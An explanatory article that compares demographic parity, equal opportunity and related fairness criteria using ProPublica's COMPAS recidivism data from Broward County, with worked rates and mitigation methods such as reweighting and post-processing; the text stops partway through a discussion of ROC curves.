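# Demographic parity, equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness: three competing definitions of fair prediction

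## How does a recidivism score become a decision, and how are its errors counted?

Courts, banks, employers and universities use statistical models to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another offence or a borrower will repay a loan. A model that sorts people into two classes based on such a prediction is called a classifier. Because the classification can lead to someone being refused a loan or held in jail, researchers have tried to define what it means for a classifier to treat groups such as races or sexes fairly. They have produced many conflicting definitions, and three of the best known are demographic parity, equal opportunity and counterfactual fairness. Demographic parity and equal opportunity compare rates between groups. Counterfactual fairness compares the model's prediction for one person with what it would have predicted had that person's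 race or sex been different.

Much of the argument has centered on one case, the COMPAS recidivism score in Broward County, Florida. Recidivism is a return to crime, which in practice usually means a new arrest. In 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published scores and arrest records for thousands of people booked into jail there. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, thinks this may be the most used data set in the field.

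### What goes into the score

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is made by Northpointe, now trading as equivant, which the statistician Tim Brennan and the corrections official Dave Wells founded in 1989. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, COMPAS uses 137 questions, which staff answer from criminal records or put to the defendant. The questions cover topics such as past arrests, parents in prison, friends who take drugs, and fights at school, but none is about race.

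The COMPAS risk score leaves out most of the questionnaire answers. In its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant said that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the questions measure "needs", meaning problems such as addiction that a probation officer might try to treat. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists 25 questionnaire items for the general recidivism scale. Both figures can be right if several of the six inputs are themselves small scales. According to Northpointe, the main ingredients are prior criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency.

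Northpointe keeps the weights secret, but it gives the form of the calculation for a related scale that predicts violence. The score is a weighted sum of current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of non-compliance, and problems with work and schooling. Age has a large effect. The guide describes a hypothetical man of 51, first arrested at 33, who scores only 3 out of 10 for violent risk even though his history of violence puts him in the top tenth of offenders. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8.

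The sum is a raw number, which for general recidivism ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 among the 7,381 offenders in Northpointe's composite reference sample, or "norm group". Northpointe converts it to a score of 1 to 10 by ranking the norm group's raw numbers, dividing the ranking into ten roughly equal parts, and giving each new defendant the number of the part into which their raw number falls. With the composite group, a raw number above −0.4 gives a score of at least 5, and one above 0.2 gives at least 8. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled low, 5 to 7 medium, and 8 to 10 high.

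A COMPAS score is a rank, not a probability. A 4 means that about 30% of the norm group were rated less risky and 60% more risky. Finding out how many people with a 4 are later arrested again requires following them and counting those who are.

### From the score to the judge

Broward County adopted COMPAS to relieve its jails, which a court-appointed monitor had overseen since 1994 after a lawsuit by inmates. In 2008 the sheriff's office decided to use the score to find defendants it could safely release before trial, instead of building another jail. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010), a study for the sheriff's office, describes how the scores are produced and used. Staff interview the defendant at the main jail and check criminal and driving records, which takes about twenty minutes in total. The software then returns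 scores for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. These go to the judge who decides on release at the first hearing.

A combined score also guides the supervision of defendants who are released. A score of 1 to 5 means a weekly telephone call and a visit every other month. Defendants who score 6 or 7 must be in touch with a case manager several times a week, and the protocol recommends electronic monitoring for scores of 8 or higher. These tiers do not quite match the labels, because a 5 would count as medium but brings the lightest supervision.

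The score's influence on the judge is hard to establish, and Blomberg and colleagues could not determine it. John Hurley, who presided over most of the release hearings, told ProPublica that the scores had helped when he was new to the job but that he had not relied on them for a couple of years. He once raised the bond of two teenage girls, who had taken a child's bicycle and scooter, from the recommended $0 to $1,000 each. COMPAS had rated one girl high risk and the other medium risk, but Hurley could not recall whether the scores had played any part in his decision.

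There is some evidence that scores influence decisions at a later stage, sentencing. In *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, Bahl, Topaz and colleagues compared Broward court records from before and after the county introduced COMPAS. They found that judges became less likely to confine people whom COMPAS rates as low risk and more likely to confine those it rates as high risk. But the sheriff's office told ProPublica that the county does not use risk assessments in sentencing. It is safest not to assume that a high score in these data led to detention or a low score to release, because some defendants with high scores went home, and some with low scores may have stayed in jail because they could not pay the bond.

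### How ProPublica built the data set

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the reporters' method. They obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them, by name and date of birth, to county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. In a random sample of 400 cases, they found matching errors in 3.75%.

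ProPublica counted defendants as reoffending if they were arrested for a new offence within two years, the period over which Northpointe designed the scale to predict new offences. It ignored traffic tickets, arrests for missing a court date, and charges for crimes that predated the score. Arrest is a disputed measure of crime because police may not arrest all groups at the same rate for the same conduct. After removing people whose follow-up was too short, ProPublica had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were black and 2,454 were white.

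Calculating error rates requires a yes-or-no prediction, but COMPAS gives each defendant one of ten grades. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as predictions of rearrest, citing Northpointe's remark that supervision agencies are more interested in those scores than in low ones. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), which uses the same 6,150 black and white defendants, describes this as a threshold of 4, with everyone above it flagged. The error rates depend on this threshold. When ProPublica flagged only high scores, the share of people with no new arrest who were flagged fell from 45% to 16% for black defendants and from 23% to 5% for white defendants.

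### The counts and the rates

Most of what follows uses four symbols. A is the protected attribute, a characteristic that should not lead to unfair treatment; in the Broward data it is race. X stands for a person's other features, such as age and prior arrests. Y is the outcome, with Y = 1 for a person rearrested within two years and Y = 0 for everyone else. Ŷ ("Y-hat") is the prediction, with Ŷ = 1 for a person flagged as higher risk and Ŷ = 0 for a person labelled low risk. For both Y and Ŷ, 1 is the bad result, so the favourable decision is Ŷ = 0. In examples about loans or jobs, 1 usually means a good result.

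ProPublica's counts are these:

| Defendants | Low, not rearrested (Ŷ = 0, Y = 0) | Flagged, not rearrested (Ŷ = 1, Y = 0) | Low, rearrested (Ŷ = 0, Y = 1) | Flagged, rearrested (Ŷ = 1, Y = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 990 | 805 | 532 | 1,369 | 3,696 |
| White | 1,139 | 349 | 461 | 505 | 2,454 |

Dividing counts in the table gives five rates. The notation P(Y = 1 \| A) means the share of a group with Y = 1, and any further condition to the right of the bar limits the calculation to group members who meet it.

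| Rate | What it measures | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, P(Y = 1 \| A) | Rearrested, out of everyone | 1,901 / 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 / 2,454 = 39.4% |
| Flag rate, P(Ŷ = 1 \| A) | Flagged, out of everyone | 2,174 / 3,696 = 58.8% | 854 / 2,454 = 34.8% |
| False positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0, A) | Flagged, out of those not rearrested | 805 / 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 / 1,488 = 23.5% |
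| True positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 1, A) | Flagged, out of those rearrested | 1,369 / 1,901 = 72.0% | 505 / 966 = 52.3% |
| Positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1, A) | Rearrested, out of those flagged | 1,369 / 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 / 854 = 59.1% |

The false negative rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, is the share of rearrested defendants who had a low score. It was 28.0% for black defendants and 47.7% for white defendants.

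The false positive rate and the positive predictive value are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 805 black defendants, who were flagged but had no new arrest. Dividing 805 by the 1,795 black defendants with no new arrest gives the false positive rate, the chance that someone who is not rearrested was flagged. Dividing 805 by the 2,174 who were flagged gives 37%, the chance that a flag is wrong, and the positive predictive value is the remaining 63%. A defendant who doesn't intend to reoffend has reason to care about the first calculation, while a judge looking at a flagged defendant needs the second. The false positive rates for the two races are far apart but the positive predictive values are close, which is roughly how ProPublica could call the score biased and Northpointe could reject the charge in its *Response to ProPublica*.

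### A mistake in the follow-up

Some of these numbers are too high. ProPublica's criminal records stop at 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had a full two years of follow-up. Barenstein found that the reporters dropped these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This added 998 recidivists to the sample. Removing them shrinks the sample from 7,214 to 6,216 and lowers the two-year recidivism rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

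The mistake affects some rates more than others because of how they are defined. The false positive rate is calculated only from people with no new arrest, and the mistake added none, so that rate does not change. The true positive rate is calculated only from people who were rearrested. The mistake substantially increased their number, but the extra 998 were flagged about as often as the rest (62% against 63%), so the rate barely changes, from 72.0% to 72.1% for black defendants and from 52.3% to 51.2% for white defendants.

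Base rates and positive predictive values both depend on the proportion of defendants who were rearrested, so both fall. The base rate drops to 43% for black defendants and 30% for white defendants, and the positive predictive value drops to 55% and 49%. Barenstein's figures imply that flag rates fall less, from 58.8% to about 57% for black defendants and from 34.8% to about 32% for white defendants.

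The mistake matters less for comparisons between the races. Correcting it leaves the gap in base rates at 12 or 13 percentage points and barely changes the gaps in error rates, though the gap in positive predictive value grows from about four points to about six. ProPublica's original counts are therefore still usable for showing how the fairness criteria work, but 51.4% and 39.4% are wrong as estimates of how often Broward defendants return to jail.

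### Why deleting race settles little

All these gaps arose from a questionnaire that never mentions race. Fairness through unawareness is the idea that leaving out the protected attribute is enough to make a model fair. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, judges this generally insufficient. The problem is that other features, called proxies, correlate with the missing attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes the attribute as redundantly encoded in the rest of the data, so removing the race column leaves much of its information in other columns.

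A little algebra makes the point. If the prediction depends on X alone, a group's flag rate is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x) · P(X = x | A = a).

The first factor, the rule for flagging, no longer depends on race, but the second, the mix of features in each group, still does. Suppose a rule flags everyone with three or more prior arrests. Each race's flag rate will equal the share of its members who meet that threshold, and those shares can differ even though the rule doesn't use race.

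Johndrow and Lum (2017), in *An algorithm for removing sensitive information*, tested whether six features in ProPublica's Broward data (age, sex, adult prior offences and three counts of juvenile charges) were each statistically independent of race. None was, and the evidence against independence was strongest for adult prior offences. They then trained a model on the six features without race, and it still gave black defendants many more predicted probabilities of rearrest above one half. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, found that data on defendants' neighbourhoods hardly improved prediction in Broward but substantially widened the racial gaps in risk scores and false positive rates.

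Developers could also remove the proxies for race, but Brennan told ProPublica that items such as poverty and joblessness correlate with race and that a score without them loses accuracy. Omitting a group attribute can also make a score misleading. Broward used a version of COMPAS with no separate calibration for women, who reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. ProPublica estimated that, among people rated high risk, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) uses the same county's data to argue that a score which ignores sex overstates women's risk, and that fair treatment sometimes means taking group membership into account.

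All three criteria constrain a model's predictions, whichever inputs it uses. Demographic parity requires that the same proportion of people be flagged as high-risk in every group. Equal opportunity requires that people who are not rearrested receive the low-risk label at the same rate in every group. Counterfactual fairness requires that each person's prediction be the same as it would have been if their protected attribute had been different and everything it causes had changed accordingly.

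## What does demographic parity require, and how is a classifier made to meet it?

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, means equal flag rates. For any two groups a and b,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b).

With only two possible decisions, this means that Ŷ and A are statistically independent, written Ŷ ⊥ A. If COMPAS met this criterion, knowing a defendant's race would not help anyone guess whether COMPAS flagged them. The formula does not include the outcome Y, so whether the criterion holds does not depend on what the defendants go on to do.

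Under parity, a decision also gives no information about which group a person belongs to, as *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) points out. COMPAS flags do give such information. Black defendants are 60% of the Broward sample, but 72% of the people flagged and 49% of the people with a low score.

The same requirement can apply to a score, R, instead of a yes-or-no decision. For a score from 1 to 10, R ⊥ A means that each grade makes up the same share of every group. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) describes this as a strong criterion, because no aspect of the distribution may depend on A, and mentions a weaker one that matches only the groups' average scores and possibly their variances. The weaker criterion gives little protection against unequal flag rates once someone sets a threshold. Suppose everyone in one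 group scores 4, while half of another group scores 1 and half scores 7. Both groups average 4, but a rule that flags scores above 4 flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. If the whole distributions match, the flag rates match at any threshold applied to everyone.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the difference between the two groups' flag rates. In Broward it is 58.8% − 34.8% = 24.0 percentage points. Dwork and colleagues extend this to decisions with more than two possible outcomes by adding up the absolute differences in the probability of each outcome and halving the total. If the result is at most ε, the classifier satisfies parity "up to bias ε".

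The other common measure is a ratio, which comes from American employment law. According to Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's 1978 guidelines on hiring include a rule of thumb that an employer may be liable for discrimination if it hires from one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) writes this as a ratio of favourable decisions that must be at least 0.8. In Broward the favourable decision is the low-risk label, Ŷ = 0, so the formula becomes

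P(Ŷ = 0 | black) / P(Ŷ = 0 | white) ≥ 0.8.

The classifier labels 41.2% of black defendants and 65.2% of white defendants low risk, a ratio of 0.63. To raise the ratio to 0.8 without changing any white defendant's label, the county would have to label 52.2% of black defendants low risk, which means removing the flag from 406 of the 2,174 black defendants who are flagged.

The ratio between two groups' rates depends on which decision counts as favourable. If a classifier labels 90% of one group and 80% of another as low risk, the ratio of the low-risk rates is 0.89. It flags the remaining 10% and 20%, and the ratio of those rates is 0.5. The difference between the groups is ten percentage points either way.

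### Reweighting the training data

Developers can intervene before, during or after training, and Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, compares the three. Changing the data beforehand leaves them free to use almost any model, but may destroy patterns that were useful for prediction. A widely used method of this kind is reweighting, which Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed. It keeps every record and every label but makes some records count for more than others. The weight for someone in group a with outcome y is

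w(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y).

The numerator is how common that combination would be if group and outcome were independent, and the denominator is how common it actually is. Combinations that are rarer than independence would predict get a weight above 1. With two groups and two outcomes there are only four weights to calculate, and ProPublica's counts give these:

| Defendants | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
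|---|---|---|---|
| Black, rearrested | 1,901 | 0.906 | 1,723 |
| Black, not rearrested | 1,795 | 1.099 | 1,973 |
| White, rearrested | 966 | 1.184 | 1,144 |
| White, not rearrested | 1,488 | 0.880 | 1,310 |

After weighting, both races have a base rate of 46.6%. The developer then trains the model as usual, except that the training algorithm multiplies the penalty for each wrong prediction by that person's weight, as *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) explains. The free toolkit AIF360 includes the method. The main requirement is that the model can use weights, according to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on such tools.

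Equal base rates in the training data do not guarantee equal flag rates. Features such as prior arrests would still differ between the races after weighting, and a model could use them. Reweighting can fall short even without such proxies. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated data in which group membership was unrelated to every other feature, and trained six kinds of model on it 3,000 times. In their main model, a logistic regression, reweighting only about halved the gap in flag rates, for example from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points.

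The reason lies in what the weights do to a logistic regression that has group membership among its inputs. They shift the log-odds of everyone in group g by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | A = g),

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). This moves each group towards the overall base rate. In the simulation the two groups' base rates, 13.5% and 10%, were 0.34 apart in log-odds, but people with identical features were 0.7 apart if they belonged to different groups. The weights remove only the 0.34.

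Under this formula, a small group's predictions usually shift more, because the group has little influence on the overall base rate and so tends to sit further from it. In a model of this kind trained on the Broward data, black defendants would shift by −0.19 and white defendants, the smaller group, by +0.30. A predicted risk of 50% would become 45% for a black defendant and 57% for a white one. When the simulated minority had the higher base rate, reweighting raised the share of its true cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, while overall accuracy barely changed. Ionescu and colleagues are concerned with medicine, where a missed case may mean a missed treatment. In court, a missed case is a defendant who is labelled low-risk and later arrested, so the same shift would benefit the defendant but concern the court.

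### Adding a penalty during training

A model learns by adjusting its coefficients to reduce a loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Developers can add a second term that grows with the gap between groups:

total loss = prediction loss + λ · (m_a − m_b)².

Here m_a and m_b are the average predicted probabilities of rearrest in the two groups, and λ sets how much the gap between them matters. In each round, the training algorithm calculates both terms and changes the coefficients to reduce the total. With λ = 0, this is ordinary training. As λ grows, the model relies less on features that separate the groups, even when they predict rearrest well. The developer can instead use a constraint, which sets a maximum gap, ε. The algorithm then looks for the smallest prediction loss among models that stay within that limit.

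The penalty uses average probabilities because flag rates are hard to optimise. A tiny change in a coefficient usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the flag rate doesn't indicate which way to adjust the coefficient. But equal averages satisfy only the weak form of parity, so the developer still has to compare the groups' flag rates after training. The developer needs data on race only to calculate the penalty during training, not to score new defendants. Ferrara thinks such methods typically achieve the best balance of accuracy and fairness, but that they are limited to particular types of model.

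### Changing the outputs afterwards

Broward County could not retrain Northpointe's model, but it could change what it does with the results, an approach called post-processing. The simplest version uses only the existing labels and a random number generator.

COMPAS flagged 3,028 of the 6,150 defendants, or 49.2%. To bring both races to that rate, the county would keep each black defendant's flag with probability 0.492 / 0.588 = 0.837. It would keep all white defendants' flags and also flag each low-scoring white defendant with probability (0.492 − 0.348) / 0.652 = 0.221. On average, 354 black defendants would lose a flag and 354 white defendants would gain one.

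| Rate | Black, before | Black, after | White, before | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 58.8% | 49.2% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 37.5% | 23.5% | 40.4% |
| True positive rate | 72.0% | 60.3% | 52.3% | 62.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63.0% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 50.2% |

The gap in false positive rates shrinks from 21 points to 3 and changes direction. The gap in positive predictive value grows from 4 points to 13, because the new flags are assigned to white defendants at random and about 252 of those 354 people had no new arrest. The share of all defendants with a correct label drops from 65.1% to 61.2%.

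Much of that loss comes from ignoring the scores. The county could instead rank the defendants of each race by score and flag the top 49.2% of each list, which amounts to a separate threshold for each race. The flagged black defendants closest to the old threshold would then lose their flags, and the white defendants just below it would be flagged. With only ten grades, the cutoff would probably fall within a grade, and the county would have to choose at random among the defendants with that grade.

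Quantile matching extends this to the whole score. It finds each person's percentile within their own group, then gives them the score at that percentile in the combined population. A black defendant and a white defendant at the 70th percentile of their own groups get the same adjusted score, even if their raw scores differed. The adjusted scores have the same distribution in both groups, so any single threshold gives equal flag rates. Dwork and colleagues propose a related procedure for what they call fair affirmative action. It matches members of one group to members of the other, making the matches as similar as possible while covering the second group evenly, and treats each member of the first group like their matches.

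All these adjustments require knowing each defendant's race when the decision is made. Carnegie Mellon University's *Algorithmic Fairness (Lecture 15)* (2021) notes that this creates a legal tension, because an institution that applies different thresholds to avoid unequal results is treating people differently by race.

### Two objections

Parity requires the same share of each group to be flagged, but it doesn't restrict which people are flagged. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, as long as the percentages match. This can happen without bad intent when the lender has little data on the second group. Dwork and colleagues also describe a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a group so that their failure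 will seem to justify discrimination later. In a milder version they mention, some firms take less care to invite the best minority candidates because they know auditors will count how many they interview.

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and still be uninformative about one group. Using the Broward data, suppose the county kept COMPAS for black defendants and flagged white defendants at random with probability 0.588, matching the rate for black defendants. COMPAS would still flag 72.0% of black defendants who were later rearrested and 44.8% of those who were not. Among white defendants, the rate would be 58.8% in both cases, so a flag would give the judge no information about the risk of rearrest.

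Hardt and colleagues also object that parity rules out perfect prediction whenever base rates differ. A classifier that predicted every rearrest correctly would flag 51.4% of black defendants and 39.4% of white defendants, violating parity by 12 points. To equalise the rates with the fewest errors, it would have to flag 296 white defendants who will not be rearrested, raising the white flag rate to 51.4%. The perfect classifier would just pass the looser four-fifths rule, since its ratio of low-risk labels is 48.6% / 60.6% = 0.80. Real classifiers are far from perfect, but they face a similar loss of accuracy under parity, and Hardt and colleagues found that parity also reduced a lender's profit in their study of credit scores.

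### What can be said for parity

Räz (2021), in *Group Fairness*, re-examined the arguments in both papers and found the case against parity "rather weak". The complaint about careless selection also applies to other definitions. If the county flagged white defendants at random with probability 0.448, it would satisfy equal opportunity as defined here, since the false positive rates would match, but the white flags would be just as worthless. Equalised odds would rule this out, because it also compares true positive rates. But even equalised odds permits a judge to ignore the evidence for everyone, as in the Carnegie Mellon lecture's example of a judge who detains a defendant only if a twenty-sided die lands on 1.

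The complaint about perfect prediction assumes that Y is worth predicting perfectly. Parity does not use Y, a feature that *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) connects with the long record of discrimination in employment, housing, credit and criminal justice. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) considers parity suitable when the outcome label can't be trusted because its measurement is flawed or biased. In Broward, where Y records arrests, part of the 12-point gap in base rates may reflect unequal policing, and a classifier that predicted every arrest correctly would reproduce that part of the gap.

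This defence is limited because biased labels would imply only that the true gap is smaller than the recorded one, whereas equal flag rates would suggest that there is no gap. Parity also corrects only each group's overall flag rate, so a model trained on skewed arrest records still ranks people within each race by how likely the police are to arrest them.

A gap might also be real but unjust. Hertweck and colleagues distinguish real gaps from mismeasured ones with an example from Reuben Binns, in which women appear less likely than men to repay loans. The gap may reflect what they call measurement bias, if lenders forgive men's late payments and the records therefore misrepresent equally reliable borrowers. Or it may reflect life's bias, if women are more often single parents and really do find repayment harder. They argue that both can be unjust, since the women are responsible for neither.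 This suggests that parity should be enforced if the groups began with equal potential and either mismeasurement or injustice then produced the difference between them. Hertweck and colleagues test this rule against two counterexamples and conclude that it does not hold in general. Even when a difference is unjust, equalising this particular decision may not be the right remedy.

Sometimes equal shares are themselves the aim, as when a regulation sets a standard or a university wants its students to resemble the population. Critics of affirmative action say that it ignores merit and reduces efficiency. *On Formalizing Fairness* cites a review by the economists Harry Holzer and David Neumark, who called the empirical case against affirmative action on efficiency grounds "weak at best".

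Dwork and colleagues criticize parity but give an example where it offers real protection. A lender shows one advertisement to people with good credit and another, with worse terms, to everyone else. The protected group is a tenth of the population, and nine-tenths of its members see the worse advertisement, compared with a tenth of other people. If the lender replaces that advertisement with a hostile message, it drives away most of the protected group and keeps most of its other customers. Parity would prevent this, but a rule that similar people must get similar treatment would not, because everyone with poor credit sees the same message. A court has a less obvious reason to want equal shares of each race flagged as an end in itself, so in Broward the argument for parity rests mainly on distrust of the arrest records.

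### Parity among comparable people

A compromise is to require equal rates only among people who are alike in some relevant respect, W:

P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | W = w, A = b) for every value w.

This is conditional demographic parity. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) illustrates it with university admissions, where one might want decisions to be independent of gender overall or only within each department. At a hypothetical university, one department admits 60% of both male and female applicants, and another admits 20% of both. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 80 of 100 women to the second, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. It meets conditional parity but misses demographic parity by 24 percentage points.

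The result then depends on the choice of W. A court could compare black and white defendants with the same number of prior arrests, and would probably find a smaller gap, since prior offences differ strongly by race in these data. Whether that excuses the remaining difference depends on how people came to be arrested. If police stopped black residents more often, holding prior arrests fixed hides the effect of those stops. An employer could hide a disparity on purpose by requiring a degree the job does not need and then comparing only applicants who have one.

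### How auditors check for parity now

The usual audit is still crude. According to Ferrara, practitioners typically calculate one number, such as the difference in flag rates, and compare it with a fixed cutoff such as four-fifths. Hertweck and colleagues cite evidence that companies selling hiring algorithms treat the four-fifths rule as a hard constraint, although it is only a rule of thumb in the guidelines.

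A fixed cutoff takes no account of sample size. With 6,150 defendants, the 24-point gap in Broward has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 22 to 26 points, so chance is an implausible explanation. With 20 defendants of each race and the same flag rates, the interval would extend about 30 points on either side of the gap and include zero. Auditors run into this problem when they look at combinations such as young black women, because combining attributes quickly shrinks the group. Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a standard large-sample test for big groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones. They have also developed a test for whether group membership still affects rankings when the relevant features are held fixed. This applies the idea behind conditional parity to systems whose inner workings the auditor cannot see.

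Many auditors lack the group data that these checks require. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* notes that European data protection law restricts the collection of information on racial or ethnic origin, and that American creditors must treat applicants fairly without collecting their race or sex. Auditors can estimate group membership from clues such as where people live, but if they are poor clues, the estimated gap may be too large or too small.

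## What does equal opportunity require, and how is it enforced?

Demographic parity ignores what people go on to do. In 2016 Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that take it into account. The stricter one, equalised odds, requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute among people with the same outcome, written Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. For a yes-or-no outcome this amounts to two equations:

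P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b).

The upper equation requires equal true positive rates across groups, and the lower one requires equal false positive rates. Flag rates may still differ between groups, but only because the groups' outcomes differ. A perfect classifier satisfies both equations whatever the base rates, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group.

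Equal opportunity requires only the equation for people with what Hardt and colleagues call the "advantaged" outcome. Their main example is a loan, with Y = 1 for people who repay and Ŷ = 1 for people who get the loan. A lender provides equal opportunity if the same share of reliable borrowers gets a loan in every group. The lender may approve future defaulters at different rates in different groups, which gives it more freedom to use whatever predicts repayment well.

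### Which error matters in court

In the Broward data the coding is reversed. The people who merit the favourable decision are those with Y = 0, so equal opportunity becomes

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, black) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 0, white).

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* and University of Toronto lecture slides on COMPAS describe equal opportunity as equal false positive rates. COMPAS does not meet this requirement. Among people with no new arrest, 55.2% of black defendants and 76.5% of white defendants had a low-risk label, so their false positive rates differed by 21 percentage points.

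Many papers instead use the lending formula regardless of subject. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) splits equalised odds into "equal opportunity" and "predictive equality". *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) uses the same names for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates respectively, and some of its experiments use COMPAS data. The names are harmless when Y = 1 is the good outcome. If Y = 1 is rearrest, "equal opportunity" means that the court correctly flags people who will be rearrested at the same rate in every group. A court might want that, but it doesn't protect defendants who will not be rearrested.

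In the Broward data, a classifier could satisfy the lending formula in either of two ways and still fail equal opportunity as defined here. If the county removed flags from black defendants at random, it would have to remove 27% of them to lower the true positive rate to the white rate of 52.3%. The black false positive rate would then be 32.6%, still nine points above the white one. If the county instead flagged low-scoring white defendants at random until 72.0% of the white defendants later rearrested had a flag, matching the black rate, it would wrongly flag another 471 white people, and the white false positive rate would rise to 55.1%.

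### Which error rates the county can reach

Hardt and colleagues enforce their criteria by post-processing. The county would leave COMPAS alone and choose two probabilities for each race: p, the chance that a flagged person keeps the flag, and q, the chance that a person with a low score gets one. The new error rates are

new false positive rate = p · FPR + q · (1 − FPR)

new true positive rate = p · TPR + q · (1 − TPR),

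where FPR and TPR are that race's existing rates. Plotted with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis, the reachable combinations fill a parallelogram. Its corners are flagging nobody (0%, 0%), flagging everybody (100%, 100%), the labels as they stand, and the labels reversed. For black defendants the last two are (44.8%, 72.0%) and (55.2%, 28.0%). Every point inside the parallelogram corresponds to some choice of p and q, and no rule that uses only race and the existing label can reach a point outside it.

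Equalised odds requires one point that lies in both races' parallelograms, while equal opportunity, in its Broward form, requires only one point in each parallelogram, with both on the same vertical line. The county then picks the option with the lowest expected loss, given a loss for each kind of error. With two races, there are four probabilities to find and the expected loss is linear in them, so this is a linear program, a standard problem that software solves instantly.

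The county could provide equal opportunity by lowering the black false positive rate to the white rate. To do this, it would remove the flag from each flagged black defendant with probability 1 − 0.235 / 0.448 = 0.477. That would remove about 1,037 flags, 384 from people with no new arrest and 653 from people who were rearrested. The low-risk share among black defendants with no new arrest would rise from 55.2% to 76.5%. But the false negative rate for black defendants would also rise, from 28.0% to 62.3%, compared with 47.7% for white defendants.

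The county could also meet the criterion by treating white defendants worse. If it flagged each low-scoring white defendant with probability 0.279, the white false positive rate would rise to 44.8%. This would not help any black defendant, and it would wrongly flag 318 more white defendants.

Neither of these options satisfies equalised odds, because each leaves a gap in false negative rates. The best point in both parallelograms has a false positive rate of 38.3% and a true positive rate of 61.6%. To reach it, the county would remove 14.5% of black defendants' flags and flag 19.4% of low-scoring white defendants.

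| Rule | False positive rate, black | False positive rate, white | False negative rate, black | False negative rate, white | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS as it stands | 44.8% | 23.5% | 28.0% | 47.7% | 65.1% |
| Equal opportunity, clearing black defendants | 23.5% | 23.5% | 62.3% | 47.7% | 60.7% |
| Equal opportunity, flagging white defendants | 44.8% | 44.8% | 28.0% | 34.4% | 62.0% |
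| Equalised odds | 38.3% | 38.3% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 61.6% |

Flagging extra white defendants provides equal opportunity with fewer total errors than clearing black defendants. But clearing black defendants does less harm if a wrong flag is more than about 1.1 times as bad as a missed rearrest. Most people would probably set the ratio higher, since a wrong flag can help keep someone in jail who would have committed no crime. The better choice therefore depends on how the two errors are weighed, which the definition of equal opportunity does not specify.

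ProPublica's follow-up mistake barely changes the error rates in the table, but it affects the share of correct labels, which depends on the base rates. Equalising the error rates widens the gap between the positive predictive values, which under equalised odds are 63.0% for black defendants and 51.0% for white defendants.

### Using the scores

As with demographic parity, the county can do better by using the scores than by clearing people at random. To see how, an analyst can draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve by moving the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom and plotting the false positive rate and true positive rate at each step. A high threshold gives a point near (0%, 0%), a low one gives a point near (100%, 100%), and a useful score produces a curve above the diagonal between them. Hardt and colleagues draw a separate curve for each group. If the curves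 coincide and each threshold falls at the same point on both, the score satisfies equalised odds at any threshold. If the curves coincide but the thresholds fall at different points, the score can satisfy equalised odds with a separate threshold for each group.

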